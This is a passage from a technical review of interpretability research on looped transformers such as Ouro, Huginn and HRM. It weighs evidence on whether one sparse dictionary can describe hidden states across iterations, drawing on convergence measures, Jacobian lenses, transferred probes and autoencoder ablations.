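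Blayney and colleagues also trained small Parcae-style models with at most 16 loops, replacing A with a single number ρ. With ρ = 0.25, the states and mixing stages stayed stable for up to 128 loops. With ρ = 1, the states kept growing, the stages drifted and the predictions got worse beyond the training range. A shared dictionary trained on the first 16 iterations would probably transfer to later ones with ρ = 0.25 but not with ρ = 1.

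### Ouro keeps moving

Ouro's failure to converge matters less in ordinary use than the table might suggest. Ouro was trained with four loops, and iteration 128 is far outside that range, so distance from the state at iteration 128 isn't a good guide to how similar the first four iterations are. Blayney and colleagues found that even in Ouro, the change between successive iterations shrank to a low level. Its states seem to drift slowly in the long run instead of making large jumps.

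Within the four loops, however, the state changes a great deal. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* compares every intermediate state with the final one by cosine similarity, after standardising the states so that a few coordinates with very large variance don't dominate the result. In Ouro, similarity to the final state drops sharply at the start of each new loop and then recovers steadily through the 24 or 48 layers. In the looped version of Qwen3, which keeps most of the old state at each repetition, similarity rises much more smoothly.

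Ouro's deep supervision probably causes these drops, because the early layers of each new loop have to convert a state prepared for prediction back into one they can process. Blayney and colleagues found evidence of this when they applied the model's output layer to intermediate states and saw prediction accuracy fall and then rise again within later loops. A shared dictionary for Ouro is therefore better trained on states from the same point in the block, because states from the end of loop 2 and the middle of loop 3 are likely to differ more than states from the ends of both loops.

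Even at the same point in the block, Ouro's states change between loops in at least one respect. Blayney and colleagues measured residual entropy, which is low when a few directions account for most of the variation among the states in a text and high when the variation is spread over many. In Retrofitted Llama and Parcae, residual entropy follows a pattern in every loop similar to that in an ordinary model. In Ouro, it changes substantially from loop to loop. They suspect this is caused by the normalisation after each loop, which periodically removes massive activations, the few extremely large values that dominate the state in many transformers. A dictionary would therefore probably need more active latents for some loops than for others, so a TopK autoencoder with the same k throughout could look worse at one loop only because k is too small there.

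Ouro has no input injection, which is an advantage for studying persistence. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) calls this design a "carry loop". If a property of the prompt is still present at loop 4, the block must have retained or rebuilt it.

### Huginn settles, but not all at once

Huginn's states converge, but its layers show no stages that resemble those of an ordinary model. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to its normalisation of the state at every layer, which stops massive activations from forming. As evidence, they report that Retrofitted Llama's stages no longer resembled those of the ordinary model after they removed its massive activations by switching off one feed-forward output. Experiments on ordinary transformers are therefore a less reliable guide to Huginn, since its layers don't seem to divide the computation in the same way, but the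 absence of such stages isn't evidence against sharing a dictionary across iterations.

Some of Huginn's states don't reach a fixed point. Geiping and colleagues had noticed that some tokens' states keep circling, which they called orbits, and others keep moving in one direction, which they called sliders. Blayney and colleagues found that such cases made up about 0.02% of tokens over the GSM8K test set without a system prompt, and 0.14% with a long prompt describing the model's personality. They set the detection thresholds by eye and warn against relying on the exact values, but the behaviour stayed rare across the settings they tried. These tokens are too rare to affect average reconstruction error much, though an orbiting token could produce a latent that repeatedly appears and disappears.

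More tokens differ in how long they take to settle. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) measures the relative change

ρ(t) = ‖h(t) − h(t−1)‖ / ‖h(t−1)‖

for each token, and counts a token as converged once ρ stays below 2% for the rest of the run. In Huginn, tokens in the same sequence converged at different iterations. Position in the text explained little of the difference, with a rank correlation of only 0.14.

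A single cutoff such as "iteration 8" therefore won't separate changing states from settled ones. Sampling certain iterations more often to keep settled states from dominating the training data would still include many tokens that have already settled in early iterations, and would miss some that are still changing in later ones. Weighting each token by its own ρ would be more precise. The variation is also another reason to expect features to start at different times on different inputs, which a crosscoder latent can't represent.

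Blayney and colleagues used linear probes to measure when the contents of the states become useful, which can't be inferred from the convergence of the whole state. The probes are simple classifiers trained to read the answer to a multiple-choice science question from the states. Their accuracy on Huginn rose sharply over roughly the first ten iterations and then levelled off. So the states gain linearly readable information about the answer during about the first third of a standard 32-iteration run. If a dictionary can find features that emerge, it should find many of them in those iterations.

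### Keys and values

Keys and values give more detail about how the state changes, because each is a linear projection of the state at a given layer, usually after normalisation. Attention uses the keys to select which positions to read and then copies the values from them. *Looped Latent Attention* tracks these vectors across iterations to compress the attention cache. Both keys and values approach their final form over Ouro's four loops and Huginn's 32 iterations, and the values settle more slowly than the keys in both models.

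Keys and values are computed from the same state, but keys settle sooner. The part of the state read by the value matrices is therefore still changing when the part read by the key matrices has nearly settled. This suggests that different features may settle at different times within one token. A single number for the whole state would not show these differences, but tracking each feature's activation across iterations with a shared dictionary could.

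For Ouro, *Looped Latent Attention* also measures how many directions a token's four keys or values, one from each loop, occupy within an attention head. The strongest direction carries about 60% of their squared length. It would carry 100% if the four vectors were identical, and 25% if they were equally long and at right angles to each other. Differences between loops account for only 6% of the variance in keys and 17% in values, and most of the rest reflects differences in content. A token's key at loop 1 thus seems much more similar to its key at loop 4 than to the keys of unrelated tokens.

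Across layers and across attention heads, the vectors occupied nearly as many directions as they could. The contrast with iterations fits the view that iterations are easier to share than layers. It is weak evidence, though, because different layers use different key and value matrices, so even identical states would produce different keys at two layers.

The compression method itself resembles a crosscoder. For each token, layer and head, it joins the keys from all loops into one vector x and computes

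c = (x − μ) W_down

x̂(t) = c W_up(t) + μ(t),

with a separate code for the values. The main difference is that c is short and dense, while a crosscoder's code is long and sparse.

In Ouro-1.4B, this method reduced the 1,024 key and value numbers per head to 256. The compressed model scored 80.0% on a sample of GSM8K problems, against 79.4% for the original on the full test. A separate set of runs at the same compression scored only 59%, so the result depends on the details of training and decoding. On Huginn, the method needed only a singular value decomposition, with no training. It reduced 6,144 numbers per head to 192, and the compressed model's most likely next token matched the original's 95.4% of the time.

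These results suggest that states at different iterations are closely related, but they support a crosscoder more directly than a shared dictionary. The method has a separate decoder for each iteration, so it would work just as well if every direction rotated predictably between iterations. It also needs those separate decoders or something like them. When *Looped Latent Attention* stored only the last loop's keys and values and reused them at every loop, Ouro's GSM8K score fell to zero. The reused keys and values differed from the true ones by 35% and 60%, respectively.

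When Zhu and colleagues made the same substitution only during generation, it barely affected GSM8K, though sharing entries while the model processed the prompt did more harm. *Looped Latent Attention* describes a decoder that substitutes the reconstructed entries in a second pass over the whole text, including the prompt. That difference probably explains part of the gap between the two results, but the fall to zero is much larger than the loss Zhu and colleagues saw from sharing entries in the prompt. Neither experiment explains the rest of the gap, though the early loops do something with the prompt that the final keys and values can't replace.

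### The same weights doing different work

Hidden states can change between iterations even if the block does the same thing to them each time. Finding out whether the block's function changes requires following particular weights across iterations. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues, 2026) does this in an image classifier that applies a single transformer layer 12 times. The base model has 8.6 million parameters and classifies 77.9% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 78.9% for an ordinary model with 12 separate layers and 86.6 million parameters.

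The layer behaves differently at different steps. Its attention locates the main object best around the middle steps, while classification accuracy stays low early on and rises sharply only after about step 6. Byra and colleagues also generated images that most strongly activate a given output coordinate of the feed-forward network. For the three coordinates they show, these images were simple textures at early steps and more structured patterns at later ones.

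The test can't show whether the coordinate's function changed or only its inputs, so it doesn't rule out a shared dictionary, although one latent might need several labels. The layer might respond to the same direction in the state at steps 2 and 10, while ten steps of processing allow that direction to depend on more complicated properties of the image. A shared latent would then correctly describe how the layer works, even though its strongest examples would vary with the step. The result is best treated as an illustration, because there are only three examples and individual coordinates are generally hard to interpret.

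Their pruning experiment gives stronger evidence. A singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into a sum of parts,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

each of which reads one direction v from the state and writes one direction u. For every part and every step, Byra and colleagues estimated how much the classification loss would change if they weakened that part at that step alone. They then kept the most important parts and removed the others without retraining. With 60% of the value matrix's parts gone, accuracy was about 54% when each step kept its own most important parts, and about 23% when all steps kept the same ones. Assigning the chosen sets to the wrong steps also reduced accuracy, so the timing matters.

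The chosen sets still overlapped a lot. Compared with random selection, many more parts were kept at 9 to 12 of the 12 steps, and fewer were kept at 5 to 8. Byra and colleagues call this a persistent backbone. If a dictionary had the same structure, many latents would be active throughout the run and others only at a few steps, with fewer in between. A shared dictionary can represent both kinds, so specialisation by step isn't in itself an argument against sharing.

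The overlap also depended on the type of token. The importance of each part stayed fairly stable over the run for the image patches but changed much more for the summary token that produces the classification, with a marked shift in the feed-forward network around steps 8 and 9. In a language model, the final token of a prompt might similarly change more between iterations than earlier tokens, though nobody seems to have checked.

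Byra and colleagues also compared whole states using a similarity measure called CKA, which was highest between neighbouring steps and fell as the steps got further apart. Because CKA is unaffected by rotation, the score would be perfect if every state at step 6 were a rotated copy of the state at step 5, even though a dictionary fitted at step 5 would fail at step 6.

### Experts that change between iterations

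In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The router's selections make changes in function easy to observe. Huang and colleagues trained a Huginn-style model of this kind on 500 billion tokens. It repeats 12 layers eight times, and each layer uses two of its 25 experts per token. On 48 test inputs, the highest-ranked expert for a given token and layer changed from one iteration to the next 49.4% of the time.

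If the router picked among equally popular experts at random, the highest-ranked one would change 96% of the time, so the choices in successive iterations are clearly related. The 49.4% figure may also overstate how much the computation changes. When the two selected experts swap ranks, the layer still runs both, only with different weights. And when two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the state can reverse their order.

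To test whether the changes matter, Huang and colleagues forced iterations 2 to 8 to use the two experts selected at iteration 1, but let the model adjust how much weight each received. Accuracy fell on all six tasks, by 11.2 points on MMLU, between 8.3 and 9.6 points on three others, and 1.5 and 1.0 points on the remaining two. This is good evidence that the model needs different experts in later iterations than in the first. It doesn't show that the later iterations need different experts from each other, because the first iteration is the least typical, when the model has just begun to combine random noise with the injected input. Freezing the choice at iteration 4 instead would help show whether routing stabilizes.

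Expert routing complicates sharing one transcoder across iterations, because that transcoder has to approximate 25 networks and the switching between them. Sharing is still possible in principle. Training the transcoder on every iteration also becomes more important, because the first iteration provides few examples from experts that the model uses mainly in later iterations.

### Early and late iterations

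Similar states can contain different features. Suppose that 99% of a state's squared length comes from a component common to all tokens, and that the model replaces every other feature with a new one at right angles to the old. The cosine similarity between the old and new states is still 0.99. Subtracting the average state before comparing would reveal the change. The 2% threshold in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* is much stricter. A complete replacement could pass unnoticed only if the replaced features made up 0.02% or less of the squared length. But a state that moves by just under 2% in the same direction at each of 24 iterations ends up almost half its original length from where it started.

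A hidden state can also change a lot while the same latents stay active. This happens if all of a token's features double in strength, which moves the state by a distance equal to its original length. Large changes in early iterations are therefore compatible with a shared dictionary.

It is fairly safe to predict that, in late iterations of Huginn, Retrofitted Llama and Parcae, a dictionary trained at one settled iteration will reconstruct the next iteration's states almost equally well, its latents will have flat time courses, and a crosscoder's decoder vectors will keep nearly the same length and direction. The only serious exceptions should be the rare orbiting and sliding tokens, and latents so close to their activation threshold that a tiny change in the state switches them on or off.

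The designs could differ in the early iterations. The probe results for Huginn suggest that many latents will appear within the first ten iterations, and the variation between tokens suggests that the same latent will start at different iterations for different tokens. The pruning results suggest that a core of latents will be active throughout, while others will be confined to a few iterations. These results favour a shared dictionary over a crosscoder if directions stay the same across iterations. None of the measurements tests whether they do, and reusing Ouro's final keys and values causes errors large enough to leave it in doubt. Sharing a dictionary is harder for Ouro than for Huginn because a normal Ouro run ends after four loops, before its states settle.

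## Whether a readout fitted at one iteration works at another

If features keep their directions between iterations, a tool fitted to the states of one iteration should also work on the states of another. Nobody seems to have tried this with a sparse autoencoder on a looped language model. The closest published tests use linear readouts, which turn a hidden state into scores for words or some other property.

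### The Jacobian lens

The simplest of these readouts is the logit lens. It applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state as if that state were the final one, and lists the highest-scoring words. This works only if the intermediate state uses the same coordinates as the final one, so in the early layers of an ordinary transformer the words often make no sense.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for changing coordinates with what they call the Jacobian lens. They start from how a small change to the state at one layer would change the final state. For small changes, this relationship is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. The lens is the average of that matrix over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

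J(v→t) = average of ∂h(t)/∂h(v).

Here v is the layer the state comes from, and t is the target layer, originally the final one. Multiplying h(v) by J(v→t) and applying the output layer gives a list of words that the state would, on average, make the model more likely to say. J(v→t) is averaged over prompts because a single prompt's Jacobian also reflects how the model uses a concept in that context.

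The lens gives every word a direction at layer v. If u is the output layer's vector for "Italy", the direction for "Italy" is J(v→t)ᵀu, scaled to length 1. These directions form a kind of dictionary, though nobody trained it to reconstruct states.

### Unrolling the loop

Wang and Reid extended the lens to Ouro-2.6B and to Huginn running 16 iterations. Their method, virtual unrolling, treats each virtual layer as a separate layer of a very deep ordinary network. The main difficulty is that a standard recorder keeps only the last iteration's states. It uses a hook, a piece of code that saves a layer's output each time the layer runs, and each save overwrites the previous one, so for Ouro it would return 48 states instead of 192. Wang and Reid give each virtual layer its own stand-in, with a hook that responds only when that virtual layer runs. They can then differentiate through the whole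 unrolled computation.

They warn of three more errors that produce no error message. If the user gives Huginn's code a single number of iterations, it runs them all without tracking gradients, so every Jacobian through the loop is zero. Huginn also draws a new random starting state for each run unless the user fixes the seed. Gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing layers during the backward pass, triggers the hooks again and makes the count wrong. Overwritten states and unmatched random starts could also spoil a dictionary's training data. One safeguard is to check that each physical layer gives different states at different iterations, and that the last virtual state reproduces the model's own output.

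At first, Wang and Reid used the final output as the target for every lens. On Ouro, these lenses produced punctuation throughout the first three loops, although other lenses later produced meaningful words there. After many layers, a small change has different effects on different prompts, and these effects mostly cancel when averaged. On a scale where the identity matrix has size 1, Ouro's average Jacobian has size 1.24 one layer before its target, but only 0.13 to 0.3 from more than a loop away.

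They therefore fitted separate lenses to the end of each Ouro loop and to the ends of Huginn's iterations 4, 8, 12 and 16. With a target at the end of every iteration, Huginn's readable content levelled off after the first few iterations and stayed roughly constant until the coda. With only the four targets, it had appeared to build up steadily over the run, an artefact of later states being closer to their targets.

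### How similar the lenses are

To compare lenses from different iterations, one has to match their distances from their targets. These are the cosine similarities between the matrices:

| | Huginn-0125 | Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Same distance from own target | 0.9991 | 0.885 |
| Same distance, middle band of layers | not given | 0.932 |
| Different distances | 0.43 | 0.716 |
| Random pairs | not given | 0.555 |

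Huginn's first figure compares lenses that target the ends of iterations 8 and 12. Once rescaled to the same size, the two matrices differ by only about 4%. Shifting one of them by a single iteration reduces the cosine between them to 0.43, because the lenses then cover different amounts of computation.

The derivatives depend on the state as well as the weights, so sharing weights doesn't guarantee such close agreement. But the derivatives would also agree closely if the states were near a fixed point, which makes the result less surprising at iterations 8 and 12 than it would be at the start of the run. Wang and Reid conclude that the core applies the same average map at every iteration. The 0.9991 figure doesn't show how well this holds for the first few iterations alone, where new features are most likely to appear.

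Ouro's agreement is looser, with a cosine of 0.885, which means that the rescaled matrices differ by about 48%. Some of the similarity arises because every layer adds its output to the incoming state, so all the Jacobians share something like an identity matrix. This probably accounts for much of the 0.555 similarity between random pairs. Still, the matched lenses are clearly more alike than random pairs, and their 32 most amplified directions overlap at 0.83 to 0.86, compared with 0.016 by chance. Loops 3 and 4 agree at 0.988, so the earlier loops must account for most of the difference.

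When the target is the final output, the shared weights don't make Ouro's lenses more similar. Lenses from the same physical layer in different loops have a cosine of 0.676, compared with 0.711 for pairs in general. This isn't evidence against a shared dictionary, because lenses from the same layer in different loops describe very different amounts of computation. For example, layer 10 (counting from zero) has 181 virtual layers between it and the final state in the first loop but only 85 in the third.

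A lag-tied CLT assumes that a latent's effect depends only on how many iterations have passed. Judging by the matched lenses, the average effect of a small change in Huginn does seem to depend only on that, but the effect on a particular prompt may not. Wang and Reid compared the average Jacobian over a long span with the product of the average Jacobians over its two parts. The cosine similarity between them was 0.94 to 1.00 for Ouro, split at the ends of loops, but 0.25 to 0.84 for Huginn. The derivatives in successive stretches of Huginn's computation must therefore vary together from prompt to prompt, and multiplying separate averages leaves this out. A lag-tied CLT for Huginn would need a separately learned decoder for each lag, because powers of one average matrix would be inaccurate. Even then, it could be wrong about individual prompts.

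### "Italy" in two of Ouro's loops

Wang and Reid also tested whether a concept found in one loop carries over to the next. They gave Ouro a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The word "Italy" isn't in the prompt, but loop 2's lens decodes it from the middle layers of loop 2, and loop 3's lens does the same in loop 3. They then used an average Jacobian to map the state from the middle layers of loop 2 to those of loop 3.

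The mapping did not preserve "Italy". The word's strength in the mapped state was about a tenth of its strength in the real one, and no greater than for control words. The mapped state as a whole still had a cosine similarity of 0.31 to 0.45 with the real one, higher than the 0.19 for an ordinary 27-billion-parameter Qwen model over 39 layers, where the mapping did preserve "Italy". Mapping within a single loop of Ouro also preserved it.

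Wang and Reid attribute the failure to deep supervision, which prepares the state for prediction at the end of each loop, so the next loop has to convert it back into one its middle layers can use. By the end of loop 3, the model's top prediction for the next word already matches its final prediction for 92% of tokens. The conversion seems too nonlinear for an average matrix to approximate.

This explanation is plausible, but the test tracks only one concept in one prompt. Distance may also have contributed to the failures, because the successful tests within a loop spanned 11 to 23 layers and the failed ones across the boundary spanned 32 to 60. The only success over a comparable distance comes from a different, much larger model. The average could also hide a real connection if changing "Italy" in loop 2 affects loop 3 strongly but differently on each prompt.

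### Rebuilding a concept in the same coordinates

The "Italy" result does not rule out a shared dictionary, because persistence and sharing have different requirements. For "Italy" to persist linearly, its presence in loop 2 has to produce its presence in loop 3 in a consistent way. A shared dictionary only requires "Italy" to have about the same direction in both loops. Loop 3 could recompute the answer and write it along that direction, so one shared latent would be active in both loops even if the average linear map between them transmitted nothing.

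The similarity of Ouro's lenses makes it likely, though not certain, that a shared dictionary would lose little by using one latent for both loops. The cosine between two lens matrices is roughly the cosine between the directions they give to a randomly chosen output vector. If the directions for "Italy" in the two loops have a cosine of 0.932, a latent pointing halfway between them captures (1 + 0.932)/2 ≈ 97% of the squared strength of each. At a cosine of 0.885, it captures 94%.

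However, output vectors for real words aren't random, and Wang and Reid don't report the cosine between the two directions for "Italy". They also read each loop through its own lens. Reading loop 3 through loop 2's lens would be a more direct test, and they could easily run it with the lenses they already have.

A dictionary latent shared across iterations could stay active because the network stores the information or because it recomputes it each time, and the latent's activity alone doesn't show which. Huginn's answers stay readable over many iterations, but Wang and Reid's interventions suggest that the core keeps recomputing them from the injected input.

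### What similar lenses leave untested

A lens direction shows what the rest of the block responds to, while an autoencoder's decoder has to match what the states contain. If the block writes a feature along one direction in loop 2 and another in loop 3, and both have the same dot product with the lens direction, the lens would read the feature equally well in both loops, but a sparse autoencoder might need two latents to reconstruct it. Similar lenses across loops are therefore more direct evidence for a shared encoder than for a shared decoder.

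Lens directions account for only a small part of the state. When Wang and Reid reconstructed each state from up to 50 word directions, the reconstructions explained 21.5% of the variance in Ouro, 10.2% in Huginn and 4.3% in Qwen. The shared autoencoders that Lawson and colleagues trained on Pythia models explained about 90% with 32 latents. The comparison is a little unfair because the lens was never meant for reconstruction, but these word directions can't express most of what a dictionary has to represent.

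The basic lens misses some content by design. Gurnee and colleagues note that it finds only concepts with a single-token name. It also can't detect content that isn't currently influencing its target, such as a fact the model holds but isn't using. A dictionary trained on states has neither restriction.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, add that the lens favours "coherent features", roughly the directions along which small changes grow strongly and consistently. When a feature's effects vary with context, they tend to cancel in the average. If features with consistent effects are also the most likely to keep their directions across iterations, lenses will make the whole state look more stable than it is.

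### Moving trained probes between loops

A trained probe avoids some of these problems, because it learns from the states themselves. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained linear probes on one loop of an Ouro-2.6B model and applied them unchanged to other loops. The model was a version with extra reasoning training. Each probe compared two candidate answers to a question using

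score = w · (h_A − h_B),

where h_A and h_B are the states for the two answers, averaged over tokens. A positive score means that the probe prefers answer A.

When tested on loop 4, probes trained on loops 2 and 3 came within 0.02 of the accuracy of probes trained on loop 4. Probes trained on loop 1 did much worse, losing 0.11 to 0.21 in accuracy. On its own, this would suggest that the first loop stores the information along a different direction.

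But probes trained on loop 4 worked almost as well on loop 1 as probes trained on loop 1. The differences were −0.021 at layer 16 and +0.009 at layer 24, while a probe pointing in an unrelated direction would have lost 0.12 to 0.15. Kirin's preferred explanation is that loop 1 uses much the same direction but encodes the information weakly, so a probe trained there gets a noisy estimate of that direction.

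The evidence is weaker at layer 8. The loop-4 probe lost 0.045 on loop 1, where loop 1's own probe beat a control with shuffled labels by only 0.06, so most of the usable signal may have been lost. Kirin acknowledges that this layer may store part of the information differently on the first loop.

Three other Ouro models showed the same poor transfer from loop 1 to loop 4, but Kirin didn't test the reverse direction on them. In Huginn, a probe trained at the first iteration lost 0.093 at the eighth. It lost nothing measurable at iterations 2 to 4, but that is weak evidence of transfer because the information was still barely readable there.

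The asymmetry matters when comparing per-iteration dictionaries, because a dictionary trained on loop 1 may fail on loop 4 due to a weak signal in its training data rather than a change of direction. Testing the loop-4 dictionary on loop 1 would help separate the two explanations.

Probes of this kind should transfer more easily than a sparse autoencoder because they subtract one state from another, which removes any shift in the average between loops. Multiplying both states by 2 also doesn't change the preferred answer. An autoencoder with a fixed centre and fixed activation thresholds is sensitive to both the shift and the scale. Kirin's result therefore supports a shared direction for one property in loops 2 to 4, and probably in loop 1. A shared dictionary might still need separate centring and scaling for each loop to find that direction.

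### The logit lens and the coda lens on Huginn

In an earlier study, *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that readouts can disagree sharply between the layers inside Huginn's core. They ran the model for 16 iterations on 100 arithmetic questions, each with two operations on single-digit numbers. At every virtual layer, they applied the logit lens and a second readout, the coda lens, which first passes the state through Huginn's two closing layers.

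The two readouts worked at different layers. At the first three core layers, the logit lens returned many numbers among its top five words, as expected for arithmetic. At the fourth, it returned almost none, and its top words on one question included "friendships" and "impulse". Nearly all the coda lens's top words were numbers at the fourth layer, but at the first two layers it returned almost no numbers and instead gave general words such as "answer" and "clarification".

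The fourth layer's states evidently contain numerical information in a form that the coda can read but the output layer can't directly. Lu and colleagues suggest that this layer differs because its output feeds both the next iteration and the coda. They conclude that researchers need to check separately at each layer whether a lens applies.

The oscillation repeated at every iteration, so the disagreement is much greater between layers of the core than between iterations. This fits the plan of training one dictionary on a single physical layer and using it at every iteration. A dictionary trained on the third and fourth layers together might need two latents for the same digit.

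Wang and Reid report a different pattern for the logit lens. On eight chat prompts, the lens gave the model's actual next token a low probability throughout Huginn's core, between 0.02 and 0.045 from the third iteration on. This probability peaked at the last core layer of each iteration, where Lu and colleagues found the logit lens least useful. The studies used different prompts and measures, and Lu and colleagues looked only at the last token of each question, but it isn't clear that these differences explain the conflict. The evidence that readability depends on the layer and the readout is therefore stronger than the evidence that a particular Huginn layer is unreadable.

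A fixed lens such as the logit lens can also miss information that is present, because it has no trained parts that could adapt to a different format. Trained probes can help check for such information. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studied small looped models that follow a chain of links through a permutation. It fitted a linear probe for every depth and every step of the chain, and subtracted the accuracy of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. Lu and colleagues didn't train probes, so they may have missed information that neither of their lenses could read.

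At the end of an iteration, the model's whole output path can instead serve as the readout. In Huginn, this is the coda lens at the fourth layer. This single readout already works at several iterations. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Ouro, Parcae and a looped version of OLMo-2 had settled on their final choice for 76% to 89% of generated tokens by the end of the first iteration. But *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* reports that using the first iteration's prediction lowers the average score on seven benchmarks by 4.0 to 23.7 points, depending on the model. That paper describes the intermediate states as sharing the final state's feature space. The benchmark scores support this only for information that affects the next token, and training encourages the states to agree on that information, either by applying the output layer after every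 loop or by varying the number of iterations.

Training can make information readable at every loop without giving the loops a common readout. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) trained small models with a separate readout for each loop. In all eight configurations tested, stored facts were almost as readable after the first loop as after the last. This training doesn't require the readouts to agree, so such a model might need a separate dictionary for each loop even though its facts are readable from the first loop.

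## Sparse autoencoders trained on networks that are applied repeatedly

Lenses and probes can show whether particular directions carry over between iterations, but they don't decompose a whole state. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders to do that for small recursive models that solve puzzles and for diffusion models that generate images. The puzzle solvers are more like looped language models, because they pass a hidden state from one iteration to the next. But the diffusion experiments are more useful for choosing a dictionary, because one of them compares several designs on the same network.

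### Removing latents from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Rodrigues and Kang trained autoencoders on HRM for Sudoku, mazes and the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. They tried dictionaries of 1,024 to 4,096 latents on all three tasks and settled on 2,048, or four per dimension of the state. To test whether the model depends mostly on a small set of latents, they encoded a state, set some of its latents to zero, decoded the result and let the model continue from there. They compared zeroing the latents with the largest activations to zeroing the same number chosen at random.

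The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of correct cells for Sudoku, valid paths for mazes and correctly coloured cells for ARC-AGI-2.

| Task and model | Latents removed | Largest activations | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 16 | −3.08 | −2.13 |
| Sudoku | 32 | −12.12 | −12.37 |
| Sudoku | 50 | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Sudoku | 64 | −3.92 | −4.44 |
| Mazes | 50 | −2.99 | −3.35 |
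| ARC-AGI-2 | 50 | +1.27 | +1.28 |
| Sudoku, retrained as usual | 50 | −1.59 | −1.37 |
| Sudoku, retrained with more gradients | 50 | −29.64 | −29.63 |

Only the first row shows a statistically significant difference. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM spreads its computation across the state rather than relying on a small set of important features. HRM is normally trained with gradients through only the final update of each state within a segment. To test whether this unusual training is responsible, they trained another copy with gradients through every update in the segment (last two rows). Removing latents did far more damage in this copy, but removing the top 50 again did no more damage than removing a random 50.

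These results don't establish that the computation is distributed, because reconstruction error could explain most of them. After the intervention, the model continues from

h′ = h − (h − ĥ) − (the sum of z_i d_i over the removed latents).

The term h − ĥ is the dictionary's reconstruction error, and it is present whichever latents are removed. If this error causes most of the performance loss, the two columns will match even if the top latents are important. Rodrigues and Kang don't report a control that passes the state through the dictionary without removing any latents, so readers can't subtract the error's effect.

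The latents' activation rates make this explanation more likely. In a dictionary of 2,048 latents, Rodrigues and Kang found 704 that never activated and 1,095 that activated less than 0.1% of the time. A random set of 50 would contain about 44 of these on average. The reported rates imply that about 32 to 108 latents are active on a typical input, so removing a random set of 50 would remove only one to three of the active ones. Removing the 50 with the largest activations should change the state much more. If the damage is still the same, it probably comes mostly from the part that both interventions share. This argument assumes that Rodrigues and Kang drew the random sets from the whole dictionary, which they don't specify.

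Other rows of the table also fit. Removing 32 latents from Sudoku states lowered accuracy by about 12 points, while removing 50 lowered it by less than 4, even though the top 50 should include the top 32. Both columns moved together, so something other than the choice of latents must have differed between these runs. On ARC-AGI-2, accuracy rose by almost the same amount in both columns. With extra gradients, the two averages differ by 0.01 points out of nearly 30, which would be unlikely if the damage came from the latents themselves.

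Running the reconstruction with no latents removed would measure the shared damage. Adding the reconstruction error h − ĥ back after removing latents would eliminate that damage, because the real state would then lose only those latents' contributions.

### Ranking, changing states and labels

Even with this correction, ranking latents by the size of their activations might miss the important ones. A latent can be strongly active because it represents something constant, such as the layout of the grid. In the same dictionary, 38 latents were active more than half the time. Rodrigues and Kang acknowledge that activation size may be the wrong criterion and suggest ranking latents by their estimated effect on the output instead.

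A third possibility is that one dictionary can't describe states that keep changing. Rodrigues and Kang don't say which of HRM's 16 segments supplied the training states, which we would need to know to judge this. The only hint is a table of Sudoku latents that lists a "peak step" for nine of the latents. Seven of these peak in the first three segments and two near the end of the run. Listing peak steps would make little sense for a dictionary trained on a single segment, so they probably trained one shared dictionary on states from many segments. They don't report its reconstruction error at each segment or compare it with separate dictionaries.

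In the maze model, top latents mattered no more than random ones, and changes in the state between updates can't easily explain this. Successive states had an average cosine similarity of 0.995. High similarity can hide changes in small features, but the share of valid paths rose from 24.7% to 88.7% after the first recurrent update and then levelled off near 93%, which left little for later updates to improve.

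This explanation is more plausible for Sudoku. Rodrigues and Kang followed 200 puzzles, of which HRM solved 93. On solved puzzles, the average size of an update fell from about 3.0 to 0.09 over the run, while on failed puzzles the states kept oscillating. The training data for a pooled dictionary would therefore include many near-duplicates from solved puzzles and a much more varied set of states from failed ones. Comparing the dictionary's error on the two groups would show whether it is less accurate on the unsettled states.

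They also tested whether individual latents correspond to rules of Sudoku by correlating each latent with properties of a cell, such as whether it was given in the puzzle or broke a row, column or box constraint. A latent counted as specialised if its largest correlation was more than twice its next largest, and none met this criterion. The criterion is too strict for a latent that means "this digit breaks a rule", because such a latent should correlate with all three kinds of violation. Linear probes trained to detect the three kinds pointed in nearly the same direction, with average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. Combining the three kinds of violation into one target would be fairer. However, the largest correlation in the table is only 0.41, so none of the listed latents tracks any of these properties closely.

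### Dictionaries for one moment in the run

*Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (Miyanishi and Morimura, 2026) describes its training data more clearly. It studies HRM and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simpler successor that keeps two states but uses the same module to update both. For each model and task, one autoencoder was trained on the high-level states and another on the low-level states, each with 2,048 latents. The states all came from one point in the run, the last low-level update in the last cycle of a segment, so these dictionaries can't show whether a latent would still work at other points.

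They ranked latents by the effect of removing them and measured how much of that effect stayed within one part of the puzzle (a maze corridor, a Sudoku box or an object in an ARC-AGI grid). In HRM on mazes, more low-level latents than high-level ones had local effects. On the other tasks, most latents affected the chosen part about as strongly as the rest of the puzzle. The clearest local effects came from an HRM latent that mainly affected two corridors and another that mainly affected two Sudoku boxes.

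Ranking by effect turned up at least a few latents that a person can interpret, which supports the idea that activation size is a poor way to rank HRM's latents. But Miyanishi and Morimura selected these examples as the most readable, and many of the other high-impact latents didn't align well with any part of the puzzle. The researchers rely mainly on a different experiment, in which they add noise to one cell's state and measure where the resulting changes appear.

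In that experiment, 58% of the effect of disturbing one of TRM's high-level states on mazes stayed within one cell of the source along the path. For a low-level state the figure was 3.2%, barely above the 2.6% expected by chance. The same weights update both states, so the difference must come from the states and from when the module runs. Shared weights therefore don't guarantee that the same dictionary will suit every state they process. Training one dictionary on both kinds of TRM state and comparing it with the separate ones would test this directly.

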